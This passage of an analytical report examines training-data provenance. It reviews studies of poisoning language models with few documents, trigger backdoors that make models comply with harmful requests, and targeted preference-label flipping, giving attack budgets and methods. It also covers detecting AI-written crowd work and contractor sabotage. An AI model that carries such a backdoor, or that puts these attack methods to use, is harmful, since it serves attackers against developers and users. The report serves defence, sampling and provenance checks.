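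The documents also differed in length. The poisoning rates that Hu and colleagues give imply an average of about 200 tokens per document, against 1,680 in the earlier study by Souly and colleagues. At those lengths, 250 documents held about 50,000 tokens in the later study and 420,000 in the earlier one. By volume, the earlier study's 250 documents are therefore closer to the later study's 2,500. Neither study tested whether the number of documents or the amount of text matters more when document length changes.

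So 250 documents is not a general threshold. A freelance writer could supply 2,500 short documents (roughly 375,000 words), but only a large publisher or aggregator could insert half a million. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, because success at the highest dose rose with model size, but that is a long extrapolation from 4 billion parameters.

### Example answers from contractors

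Fine-tuning uses far less data than large-scale training, and developers often pay contractors to write it. Souly and colleagues point out that attackers could infiltrate this workforce, but add that few people have studied how feasible this is. One contractor has reported deliberate sabotage.

Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. Using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, the team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German on cue. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the full dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In a curve fitted to these results, the number needed grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. A backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests followed the same pattern.

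The developer's training settings affect how many poisoned examples are needed. The German backdoor took as few as 20 or as many as 90, depending on the size of each training update. The order of the data also matters, because when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed mostly removed the backdoor.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a similar number was enough. The fine-tuning set had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of these refusals, a number one contractor could write, made the model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. The 90 examples were 2% of the refusals and about 0.4% of the whole set.

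The attack's success rate fell to almost zero when Sanderson and colleagues went on to train the models on clean preference data. A clean later stage of training may therefore undo the work of a poisoner who can only write example answers.

### Preference labels

An annotator who compares two answers usually can't change either of them, so they can corrupt the data only by picking the wrong one. Some annotators do this out of carelessness or to save time, and others might do it to change the model. Wrong choices meant to change the model have very different effects from careless or hurried ones.

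*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of flipping labels in a set of about 102,000 comparisons used to train reward models, which learn to score answers and later guide a chatbot's training. A reward model with 1 billion parameters trained on the original labels scored 92.3 on the safety part of a public test. Flipping 5% of the labels at random did not lower the score, which was 92.8. Flipping the 0.5% of labels that did most to teach safety, about 510 comparisons, lowered it to 83.1, and flipping 5% chosen the same way lowered it to 71.8. A model with 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

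Random flips at 5% lowered the smaller model's score on general conversation from 89.4 to 84.1, while the targeted flips left it slightly higher than before, at 91.3. A developer who checked only general quality would therefore have noticed the careless annotators but missed the attack.

One annotator could easily flip 510 labels, but choosing the right 510 is harder. Shi and colleagues picked them by analysing a reward model trained on the whole dataset. A vendor could do that, but an annotator who sees only their own tasks would have to guess. A buyer can also use this analysis to clean the data, without any record of who supplied each label. When Shi and colleagues used it to discard the 4% of comparisons that did least for safety, the smaller model's score rose from 92.3 to 94.2.

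Changing a chatbot's general behaviour seems to require flipping more labels than planting a backdoor does. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing attack that makes a chatbot's answers longer by flipping 5% of labels. Many comparisons affect a reward model in overlapping ways, so an attacker can often get a similar result with fewer flips. In a dataset of 160,800 comparisons, the paper's method reduced the number of flips by 20% to 30%, depending on the model. The reduction was 8% to 13% in a dataset of 73,907 comparisons, and there was none in a dataset of 3,820.

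Even after this reduction, the attack on the largest dataset needed between 5,600 and 6,400 flips. It was also weaker, making Llama 2 13B's answers 127% longer instead of 163%. An annotator who deliberately mislabelled 200 comparisons a day would need about a month to flip that many, and any check against other annotators' answers would expose them. Kusaka and colleagues also assume that the attacker can see the whole labelled dataset, which again is more likely to be true of a vendor than an annotator.

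There is a theoretical reason to expect that altering a model takes a lot of poisoned data. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper uses a simplified chatbot that rates each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. Each comparison pulls the weights in some direction, and training settles where the pulls balance. Flipping a label changes the total pull by a fixed amount of at most 2β, where β is a setting the developer chooses.

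Suppose the attacker wants training to settle at a particular set of weights. At those weights, the honest data pull the model back towards normal behaviour with a total force of g. The flips have to cancel this pull, so the attacker needs at least g/(2β) of them.

As an invented example, suppose β is 0.1 and each of 100,000 comparisons adds 0.01 to the pull. Then g is 1,000, and the attacker needs to flip at least 5,000 labels, or 5% of them. With a million such comparisons, the minimum rises to 50,000. In this case the number of flips grows with the dataset while the share stays fixed, the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found. Yang and colleagues report a similar 2025 proof by Nika and colleagues that attackers who add new comparisons, instead of flipping old ones, must add a number that grows in proportion to the original dataset.

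The two findings are probably compatible. Someone who wants to change a chatbot's everyday behaviour has to outweigh all the honest examples of that behaviour. A backdoor depends on a trigger that honest data hardly ever contain, so there is little to outweigh, and g in the formula stays small however large the dataset becomes. Real language models are also much more complicated than the one in the proof. Yang and colleagues tested their two algorithms against each other on only 50 comparisons from real data, and they had set up the problem so that seven flips would solve it.

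### One vendor, several stages

Some vendors supply both example answers and comparisons between answers. Sanderson and colleagues tested what an attacker with access to both could do. In the comparisons, their attacker added a trigger to some prompts and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. A vendor or a worker who writes prompts could do this, but an annotator who only chooses between answers couldn't.

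They trained a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, first on example answers and then on comparisons, using DPO. The table shows how often the finished model complied with harmful requests that contained the trigger. The first column gives the share of the 4,500 refusal examples that they poisoned, and the second gives the share of comparisons that they poisoned.

| Refusals poisoned | Comparisons poisoned | Success rate |
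|---|---|---|
| 4% | none | 0% |
| none | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| none | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues treat the second and fourth rows as having the same total budget of 1.5%, but the percentages refer to different datasets. Half a percent of the refusals is only about 22 examples, so the split attack, which worked better, probably also needed fewer poisoned items in total.

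The effect was more striking with a separate reward model than with DPO. Poisoning 5% of the comparisons alone or 2% of the refusals alone achieved almost nothing, so a developer who tested each purchase separately would have accepted both. Poisoning both together worked on the larger models, though not on the 1.7B one.

This attack relies on the same trigger appearing in both datasets. When the team simulated two attackers with different triggers, the attacks didn't reinforce each other, and the later attack dominated if a prompt contained both triggers. Buying the two datasets from unrelated vendors should therefore make the attack harder, provided the developer knows who did the work, since two vendors may use the same subcontractor.

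Clean DPO training largely suppressed the backdoor when it came between the poisoned example answers and the poisoned reward model. Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program marks uses no human preferences, so poisoned comparisons can't enter at that stage. It won't necessarily remove a backdoor planted earlier, since the agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned went through the same kind of training.

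### Finding 250 documents in a million

Suppose a developer buys one million documents, 250 of which are poisoned, and checks 1,000 at random. Each poisoned document has a 99.9% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all 250 are left out is 0.999^250, or about 78%. The sample therefore has only a 22% chance of including at least one poisoned document. Raising that chance to 95% requires a sample of 12,000, which would take 400 hours to check at two minutes per document.

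These figures assume that the checker recognises every poisoned document they see. Gibberish is easy to spot, but the more effective documents in the agent study looked like ordinary technical writing. The next table gives the chance of catching at least one poisoned document if the checker recognises all, half or a tenth of those they see.

| Documents checked | Recognises all | Recognises half | Recognises one in ten |
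|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22% | 12% | 2% |
| 12,000 | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 120,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

Checking also takes more work as corpora grow. If the same 250 documents were in a batch of ten million, even a perfect checker would have to examine 120,000 documents for a 95% chance of finding one. An attacker whose backdoor needs a fixed number of documents would not have to add any more to the larger batch. Backdoors that need more poison are easier to find. With 2,500 bad documents in a million, a check of 1,000 would include at least one 92% of the time.

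Checking 12,000 documents would find about three of the 250 poisoned ones on average and leave about 247 in the batch. Records that link each document to its supplier can help the developer remove the rest. Suppose the batch came from 1,000 suppliers who each sent 1,000 documents, and one of them sent all the poison. After finding one poisoned document, the developer can delete everything from that supplier, which removes all 250 poisoned documents but only 0.1% of the batch. Without such records, the developer has to keep searching or discard the whole batch.

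The records can also make the search more effective. If they show that 50 of the suppliers are new, and the poisoner is one of these, the developer could check 20 documents from each new supplier. That is still 1,000 checks, but a quarter of the poisoner's documents are bad, so the chance that the sample includes at least one bad document rises from 22% to more than 99%.

An attacker can defeat this by opening 250 accounts and sending one bad document from each, unless identity checks link the accounts. Records that trace data only as far as a broker are also less useful, because if the broker deleted the usernames, as with the plumber's forum post, the smallest batch the developer can remove is everything the broker sold.

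Deleting poisoned documents from the dataset after training doesn't change the model. Retraining from scratch without them would remove their influence but is expensive. Further training on clean data is cheaper, but when Souly and colleagues tried it on Pythia, the German backdoor faded only slowly.

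## Studies and press investigations of paid data workers

A developer that pays for data has to rely on the people who make it. Most research on how these people respond to pay comes from crowd-work platforms, mainly Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific, where people sign up to do small online tasks. Much of what outsiders know about the companies that supply data directly to AI developers comes from the press.

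### Experiments on pay and quality

An early experiment by Mason and Watts found that higher pay led MTurk workers to do more tasks, but not to do them better. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) got a different result in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*. They paid 1,000 MTurk workers 50 cents each to proofread an article containing 20 planted spelling mistakes. After accepting the job, some workers learned that they would all get an extra dollar. Others learned that they would get the dollar only if they found at least 75% of the mistakes other workers had found, and the rest heard nothing about a bonus.

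With either bonus, workers found 1.3 more mistakes on average. The conditional bonus brought the average payment to 97 cents a worker instead of $1.50, because only about half of the workers earned it.

Ho and colleagues suspected that the unconditional dollar improved the work because MTurk workers never regard their pay as guaranteed. A client can reject the work, which costs the worker the fee and lowers the approval rating that other clients see. To test this, they promised half of the workers that finding a single mistake would be enough to get paid. With that promise, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes, and those with the unconditional dollar found 1.3 fewer. Higher pay therefore seems to have worked at least partly by giving people more to lose, which is also why it lowers the honesty threshold in the theoretical model. Mason and Watts had given their workers extra instructions,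 which may have made clearer what they had to do to get paid.

The size of the bonus mattered, since a 5-cent bonus made little or no difference. Workers who had to find every mistake that others had found did not clearly improve either, perhaps because some gave up.

Bonuses also improved results when workers compared pairs of pictures, but had little or no effect when they transcribed handwriting or speech. In the speech task, workers without a bonus got only 75% of the words right, which left plenty of room for improvement, but those who took longer did no better. Ho and colleagues conclude that a bonus helps only where extra effort produces better work. A bonus might persuade an electrician to proofread an answer about plumbing more carefully, but it wouldn't improve their knowledge of plumbing.

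Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik, in *Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research*, randomly assigned 225 Prolific workers to conditions that paid either about the US minimum wage or double that. Fewer of the better-paid workers dropped out, and higher pay was associated with more accurate work.

Good pay doesn't guarantee expertise, however. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked 73 people to decide whether the word "they" in Reddit comments meant a group, one specific person or nobody in particular. Prolific workers earned £15 an hour, a very high rate for the platform. Those who had listed "English language" as a skill were right 68.5% of the time, and the others 69.0%. Seven local students, recruited for their good results in linguistics, averaged 80.8%, but the gap was not statistically significant with so few students. Everyone on Prolific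 earned the same rate, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of pay. It does suggest that a skill listed on a worker's profile is weak evidence of who made the data.

Ho and colleagues mentioned the bonuses only after the proofreaders had accepted the job, so that different pay would not attract different people. This design isolates the effect of pay on effort, but it can't show whether higher pay attracts impostors, as the entry threshold implies. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026) is a registered trial that will test both effects. The researchers plan to recruit about 3,000 Prolific workers and vary the advertised pay, the bonuses, the technical barriers to AI use and the penalties for it. The trial is due to run until the end of December 2026.

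### Bonuses when AI can do the work

When Ho's team ran its experiments, workers had to make an effort to do well, but now they can often meet a quality target by pasting in an AI model's answer. In Hartmann's pronoun test, the best AI model was right 94.5% of the time, and only one of the 73 people did better.

Golden questions, to which the buyer already knows the right answer, are a common check on preference data. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a scheme in which each Prolific worker does nine labelling tasks, two of them golden questions, and earns a bonus worth half the base fee only by getting both right. The scheme penalises carelessness, but a worker who copied a good model's choices would probably earn the bonus too.

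A bonus for correct answers doesn't always lead people to cheat. In *ChatBench* (2025), people answered test questions alone and then with a chatbot that the researchers provided. The researchers worried that a bonus would tempt people to look up answers elsewhere, but accuracy was only 3 percentage points higher in a pilot with a small bonus than in one without. People were not randomly assigned to the two pilots.

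What a bonus rewards can also affect how much workers copy from AI. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) ran two randomised trials in which 200 Prolific workers wrote short stories and 400 wrote advertisements for a camera. Half of the workers in each trial had a chatbot they could use openly. Among these, workers offered a bonus for originality copied less of the chatbot's text into their final work than those offered one for technical quality. Their writing was also more varied as a group, although the difference was statistically significant only in the larger trial. People writing without AI produced more varied work than either group.

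Competition may explain part of this effect, because at most a quarter of entries could win the originality bonus, while everyone who met the quality standard received the quality bonus. Writing produced for the originality bonus also scored somewhat lower on technical quality, but a developer that wants human writing may get more of it by rewarding people for differing from one another than by paying more for technical quality.

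### How much paid work is secretly AI-made

In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West published the first well-known estimate of how many crowd workers use AI, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid MTurk workers to summarise research abstracts and recorded their keystrokes. Using these records and a program trained to recognise AI text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used AI. In a 2025 survey by Zhang (not the Zhang whose scoring method appears above), 34% of Prolific participants said they used AI for open-ended questions.

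The rate of suspected AI use varies widely between platforms. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed about 50 people in each of five groups in July and August 2025, asking about drones and privacy. They flagged participants who both copied text out of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted as many times as there were open-ended questions, or who admitted using AI.

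| Platform | Version of the survey | Estimated share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 5 minutes | 8% |
| Prolific | 10 minutes | 2% |
| Prolific | 5 minutes, with a request not to use AI | 0% |
| MTurk | 5 minutes | 84% |
| MTurk | 5 minutes, with copying and pasting disabled | at least 27.5% |

The five-minute survey paid $1.25 on both platforms, equivalent to $15 an hour, and was open only to people with approval ratings above 98%. Neither pay nor approval ratings can therefore explain the gap between 8% and 84%. *Are We The Baddies?* argues that researchers who pay too little may deserve the poor data they get, but on MTurk adequate pay was clearly not enough to ensure good data.

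About 41% of the MTurk participants in that comparison also had closely related internet addresses, while nobody on Prolific did. Xu and Malkin think this may indicate coordination. It could also mean that one person ran several accounts, which would make even the number of participants unreliable.

The smaller figures are rough, since 8% of 50 people is four. All four denied using AI, although the survey had promised that their answer wouldn't affect their pay. Self-reports can therefore miss some AI use, so the 34% figure may be too low for the people it covered.

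In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen AI use. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had. These are shares of researchers, not of workers. They could be too high, because researchers who had run into the problem may have been keener to respond, or too low, because others may have received AI-written answers without noticing.

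Of the same 100 researchers, 38 had collected text to train machine-learning models, so some of these answers could end up in training data. When researchers found AI-written answers, most excluded them, but about one in seven kept at least some and treated them like any other answer. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey about AI use.

### Why detection is unreliable

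Automatic AI detectors are unreliable even on long texts, and survey answers are usually short. Human judges have difficulty too. Two judges read the answers from 199 of Xu and Malkin's participants and disagreed in 17 cases with the flags based on copying, pasting and self-reports. They thought 11 flagged people had written their own answers and six unflagged people had used AI. Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who had used AI, so nobody can say which method was right.

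Speed can also be a misleading sign of AI use. Of the researchers who had seen AI use, 64% counted unusually fast work as a sign of it. But the people Xu and Malkin flagged took a median of ten minutes on the survey, compared with six for everyone else. The difference was not statistically significant.

Copying and pasting is better evidence of AI use, but only when someone does it repeatedly. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) found that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot had copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Some of their answers were obviously AI-written, but the figure is an upper limit, since people also paste text they wrote in another program or copy a word to look it up. A worker can also avoid copying the question by giving a chatbot a screenshot of it.

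A detector of AI-written answers that works tolerably well on one platform can be unfair on another where fewer people use AI. Suppose it catches 80% of AI-written answers and wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones (both figures are invented). Out of 1,000 answers on a platform where 8% of people use AI, it would flag 64 AI-written answers and 92 genuine ones. If a buyer withheld pay for flagged answers, 59% of the answers that went unpaid would be genuine. On a platform where 84% use AI, only about 2% would be.

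### What prevention achieves

The simplest measure is to ask people not to use AI. In Xu and Malkin's Prolific groups, the number of flagged people fell from four to none after such a request, although a difference that small could be due to chance. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* cites Prolific as saying that clear reminders can reduce AI-assisted answers by more than 60%. However, Rilla and colleagues cite a later study by Veselovsky's team in which up to 24% of workers used AI after the researchers had asked them not to.

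Technical barriers can produce other kinds of bad data. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on MTurk, their estimate of AI use fell, although they had to measure it differently because they could no longer count pastes. But 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. The survey recorded no keystrokes for 14% of participants, which suggests that they had altered or disabled its tracking code. Despite the block on pasting, one participant submitted a 72-word answer in a style typical of a chatbot, about having dinner with the mathematician Ada Lovelace.

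After their pilot, Rilla and colleagues blocked pasting, added tests meant to stop bots and hid an instruction in white text that people wouldn't see but software might read. The instruction was to include the word "hazelnut", and 16 participants did. Only two of the 16 had received low scores from the tool that looks for automated behaviour. Several people who had passed all the main checks also submitted identical nonsense.

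These measures resemble deposits and inspections in the theoretical model because they make faking more expensive or more likely to fail, but they can't guarantee that a person wrote the answer. Some AI agents can now fill in a whole survey and hand control back to a human when they meet a test they can't pass. Many of the agents Xu and Malkin tried identified themselves as AI and refused to continue, but a buyer can't count on every agent doing so.

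### Spam in a project for Google

The measurements above come mostly from surveys and short tasks that pay a few dollars. The contractors who train commercial models often earn more and are supervised more closely, so they could use AI at a quite different rate. Leaked documents and interviews can show that some of these contractors cheated, but not how common cheating is, because people are more likely to contact a reporter when something has gone wrong.

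Between March 2023 and April 2024, workers at Scale AI submitted large amounts of spam to Bulba Experts, a programme that was supposed to employ experts to train Google's AI systems. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, by Landymore, summarises these findings, which *Inc.* magazine reported from internal documents. According to the documents, the spam consisted of gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT. Former contractors said that many spammers still got paid, and that some who were caught came back by using a VPN, a service that hides a user's location.

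Google's projects often required advanced degrees, but a former manager who reviewed the work said that nobody verified them. According to the same person, Scale AI's staff once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team. In response to such problems, some internal guidelines excluded workers from entire countries, including Kenya and Pakistan, which would have shut out honest workers too. Supervisors were also advised to check submissions with ZeroGPT, a program that tries to detect text written by ChatGPT.

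Scale AI told *Inc.* that the story contained many inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivering anything to customers. Both accounts could be largely true, because the documents concern what workers submitted and the reply concerns what Google received. An outsider would need the delivered data to check the reply, and commercial labelling data is usually confidential. But if the former contractors are right that spammers got paid, Scale AI's payment records don't prove that the work was genuine.

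Scale AI also protected its files poorly. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider found 85 of the company's documents about projects for Google, Meta and xAI that anyone with the link could open. The documents included instructions and training data, and visitors could edit some of them. An outsider who altered a set of instructions could have changed the work of everyone who followed them, without submitting any data.

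### Contractors dismissed for using AI

OpenAI also uses contractors to improve ChatGPT, some of whom rate and criticise its answers to real users. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published in September, draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors. According to one document, a single project could involve more than 10,000 contractors. Two of the three interviewed said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One of the three admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a dismissal letter citing the "authenticity" of the work.

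Under guidance in the documents, contractors who review other people's work must not use AI detectors, which it describes as unreliable, and should judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. They also should not explain their suspicions to the worker, since that would make AI use easier to hide. This approach is more cautious than relying on ZeroGPT, but it still depends on human judgement, and an innocent worker will find it hard to answer an accusation without knowing the reason for it.

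Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI models. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using AI to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detection and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. It did not say whether it also removes the work they had already submitted, which could still reach a model.

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for "various AI companies", admitted to sometimes picking answers at random and sometimes choosing the worst ones on purpose to sabotage the training. The random choices were fabrication, because the contractor was paid for judgements nobody had made, and the deliberately bad ones were attempted poisoning. Cox's article does not link the sabotage to OpenAI.

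The contractor doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating answers too. The contractor may well be right, because random wrong labels did much less damage than well-chosen ones in the experiments on preference data. Comparing workers' ratings might expose someone who always chose the worst answer, but someone who did so only occasionally would be harder to catch because honest people also disagree.

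This is one anonymous account, so it can't show how many people do the same. It shows that a contract and regular pay don't always prevent sabotage. The contractor had felt guilty about doing this kind of work, so the motive wasn't simply to save time. Such a person could easily go unnoticed under a payment system designed only to deter lazy workers.

### Accounts for sale

Outlier, part of Scale AI, pays people around the world to write and check training data. Its rates depend on the country where an account is registered, and can be much higher in Canada or Spain than in Kenya. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a resulting black market on Facebook and WhatsApp, where people offer to buy, sell or share accounts that have already passed identity checks, including Prolific accounts.

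Opening an Outlier account requires a name, address, phone number, identity document and tax information. One account trader, apparently in Kenya, approached an AlgorithmWatch reporter who was posing as a Spanish resident. The trader wanted to use the reporter's personal details and phone number while connecting through a residential proxy, which makes internet traffic appear to come from a home in another country. The reporter received a verification message from Outlier but stopped when the system asked for a photo of an identity document. The trader claimed to obtain ten working accounts a day.

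Some of these offers are scams. Another trader asked $70 for an Outlier account, then demanded $30 more, then another $50. The reporter paid the first $100 and never got an account.

AlgorithmWatch found better evidence of account sharing when it advertised for workers under a Romanian alias. A man in Kenya showed the reporters a Canadian account and said he had used it the week before in return for half of its earnings. Another showed images of work done through an Italian account. But these were a handful of conversations with people who wanted work, so they can't show what proportion of Outlier's data comes from shared accounts.

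Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification, and that it monitors behaviour, investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary. It did not directly say whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. Its controls seem to have some effect. A Kenyan organiser complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, and an Outlier worker in Germany said the company had started banning many more people.

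### What identity checks and payroll records can trace

In the case of the Canadian account, Outlier's records could be entirely accurate and still give the wrong author. They would name a real Canadian who passed the identity check and received the pay, but a man in Kenya did the work. The records identify who was paid, and the developer has to assume that the same person made the data.

The data may still be good. The Kenyan worker said that accounts stay open if the work is of high quality, so people who share accounts have a reason to do it well. But a developer that wanted Canadian English, or the opinions of people living in Canada, would not get them. The contract is also with the Canadian rather than the person who did the work, so any rights the Canadian signed over may not have been theirs to give.

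Account records can still help a developer remove everything that came from a bad source, but only if the platform knows which accounts that source controls. If the Kenyan organiser's complaint was true, one person controlled at least 40 accounts. Related internet addresses, like those that Xu and Malkin found on MTurk, could help a platform link accounts, but residential proxies are designed to hide such connections.

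A market in accounts also limits the penalty for cheating. If a replacement account costs $100, a banned worker loses little more than that and the time it takes to find one. The trader who took the reporter's money had advertised an account that paid $35 an hour. At that rate, a worker would earn back the $100 in less than three hours.

More intrusive monitoring could fill some of the gaps. Workers on Scale AI projects told The Guardian, in *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*, that a program called Hubstaff monitored them constantly and could take screenshots of the websites they visited. A Scale AI source said the company used it to pay people accurately, not to monitor them actively. Such records might show that a worker had a chatbot open, but not who was using the computer. The monitoring also collects a great deal of private information from honest workers.

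### Work that belongs to a past employer

Press reports in January 2026 alleged that contractors had been asked to upload work from past jobs for use in AI development. If the reports are accurate, the companies involved face a problem that checks for spam or AI use won't detect, because a contractor can be truthful about their identity and supply genuine human work without having the right to sell it.

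Suppose a heating engineer wrote a report on a hospital's boilers for a former employer and now uploads it to a labelling platform. In the US and the UK, the employer normally owns the copyright in work that employees produce as part of their job. The engineer may also have promised to keep the hospital's information confidential. The platform's records will correctly show who supplied the report, and may show that the same person wrote it, but neither fact gives the platform permission to use it. A freelance engineer might own the copyright, depending on the contract, but could still have a duty of confidentiality.

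The platform can ask the engineer to warrant that they own the report. That warranty would be false, and the platform could sue over it, but one contractor is unlikely to be able to cover a large copyright claim. The employer could also pursue the platform or the developer. A developer can end up paying a large sum over how it obtained its data even when a court considers the training itself lawful, as happened in the settlement over pirated books.

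Removing names from the report would help protect the hospital's privacy, but it would not transfer the copyright or necessarily end the duty of confidentiality. It would also make the report harder to trace, so the employer might no longer recognise its own work, and a later buyer would see no sign that anyone else had a claim to it.

Payment can make this worse, because an engineer paid for realistic examples of professional work can upload an old report in minutes, while writing a new one might take days. A platform could require written permission from the former employer before accepting the report. Without permission, it could pay the engineer to write a new one about an invented building, which would cost more and might be less realistic, but would leave a much clearer record of who owned it.

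## What licensing contracts and deals show about the origin of data

A developer that licenses an archive deals with one company instead of thousands of workers. That company can sign warranties, and it may have the money to pay compensation if they are false. But it often sells work that other people made, so the developer learns where the work came from only if the company knows and passes the information on.

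### The 73 public deals

Jia and colleagues collected 73 deals from news reports and public filings and checked the collection against other people's lists. They warn that it misses many private deals and overrepresents large, English-language and American ones.

Some of the entries were never licences. Four are legal disputes, including The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI. Others are the hospital partnerships that DeepMind formed in 2016 and 2017, and Pinterest's use of its own users' pictures. The table marks the status of six entries as unclear.

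Sixteen entries have a price. Fifteen of them add up to $677.3 million, but that total combines five years of OpenAI's payments to News Corp with one year of Google's payments to Reddit. The sixteenth, the HarperCollins book licence, appears as $2,500, which is the author's share of the fee for one book.

Only six deals share revenue with the people or companies that supplied the material. The recipients are Adobe's stock-image contributors, ElevenLabs's voice actors, Mubert's musicians, HarperCollins's authors, and the news publishers that work with Perplexity and ProRata. Five of the six deals have no published amount, and the HarperCollins entry lists the price of one book but not the number of books sold. These figures are too incomplete to support Jia and colleagues' conclusion that creators' royalties round to almost zero next to the $677.3 million. They do show that outsiders usually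 can't tell whether any money reached the creators.

Rob Kelly, who keeps the log of 99 deals, told The Media Copilot in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, ProRata's publishers were still waiting for their first payment from the promised revenue share.

Public sources sometimes differ even on who bought the data. The table by Jia and colleagues lists two deals by the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, one with Microsoft for $10 million and one with an undisclosed buyer for $65 million. Neudata's *Feeding the machines*, a separate list of 52 deals, attributes both sums to Microsoft.

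Many deals may be missing from the 73-deal table. Shutterstock, an image library, told investors in its *Data Business Update* (2024) that it had 24 customers for AI training data. The table names only seven Shutterstock buyers, although it covers several more months.

### Testing the argument about one-off payments

Jia and colleagues argue that creators have no financial reason to keep records after a one-off buyout. The deals they collected only partly support this.

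Fewer of the deals are one-off buyouts than the table suggests. It marks three as recurring, but not Google's $60 million a year to Reddit or News Corp's five-year contract. At Shutterstock, 20 of the 24 customers had ordinary licences, and the company recorded the income either at the start or over the life of the contract, depending partly on when it delivered the files. A seller that delivers in batches has to keep track of what it sent, but not necessarily of who took each picture.

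Regular income doesn't guarantee good records of authorship. Reddit earns money from its archive every year but doesn't ask its users for their real names. A fixed fee can require detailed records if the seller has to divide it. HarperCollins charged per title and owed each author half, so it had to know which books it was licensing and whom to pay. A publisher that sells its whole archive for one price and keeps the money doesn't need this information to complete the sale.

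The form of payment therefore seems to matter less than whether someone has to identify a particular work or person before payment can be made. A proper test would compare the records behind lump-sum and royalty deals for similar material, but that is difficult because the contracts are secret.

### From training to answers

Later counts of deals can't be compared to measure growth because they include different things. For 2023, the table by Jia and colleagues lists 16 deals and Neudata lists five. Kelly's log includes a $100 million arrangement between The New York Times and Google that the 73-deal table omits.

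The log is more useful for showing what buyers want. Kelly told The Media Copilot that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, but that training is now the emphasis in only about 40% to 50% of deals. The rest of the market is moving towards using articles to answer users' questions.

Uncertainty about copyright may explain part of this shift. Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, argues that nobody wants to set up a system to pay for training data if a court may soon rule that they can use it for free. In The New York Times's case, the US Department of Justice has argued that training is fair use, but conceded that an output that reconstructs a copyrighted work may not be fair use.

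Announcements often don't make clear whether an article licensed for use in answers may also enter a training corpus. Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, lists a deal worth up to $50 million a year that lets Meta use News Corp's content in its AI products. Another, between Amazon and the British publisher Reach, pays by usage and covers both the Nova model and the Alexa assistant. Google's first AI deals with publishers, announced in December 2025, don't mention licensing. A reader would learn little from any of these three descriptions about what the companies trained on.

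### What contract clauses can do

Few signed licences for training data become public, but those few and lawyers' advice show which clauses a buyer or seller might ask for. The table applies six of these clauses to a home-repair forum that sells its archive to a developer.

| Clause | What it requires | Creates a record? | Moves liability? | Allows a check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty of title | The forum promises that it has the right to sell the posts | Only of the promise | Yes, to the forum | No |
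| Indemnity | The forum pays if someone sues the developer over the posts | No | Yes, to the forum | No |
| Audit right | One party may inspect the other's records | Yes, if the inspector writes a report | No | Yes, for that party |
| Deletion | The developer destroys its copies when the licence ends | Only if it must certify the deletion | No | No, and it can remove evidence |
| Resale limit | The developer may not pass the posts on | No | Yes, to a developer that breaks it | No |
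| Confidentiality | Neither party may reveal the terms | No | Only to a party that reveals them | No, and it blocks outside checks |

An indemnity gives the forum a stronger reason than a warranty to ask for the plumber's permission, because the forum would have to pay the developer's costs if the plumber sued. But it protects the developer only up to the amount the forum has agreed to pay and can pay. If the forum sold the archive for $500,000 and capped its liability at that amount, a successful $20 million claim by its users would leave the developer to pay the other $19.5 million.

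A larger indemnity could also give the developer less reason to pay for its own check of where the posts came from, if the seller is rich enough to cover any loss.

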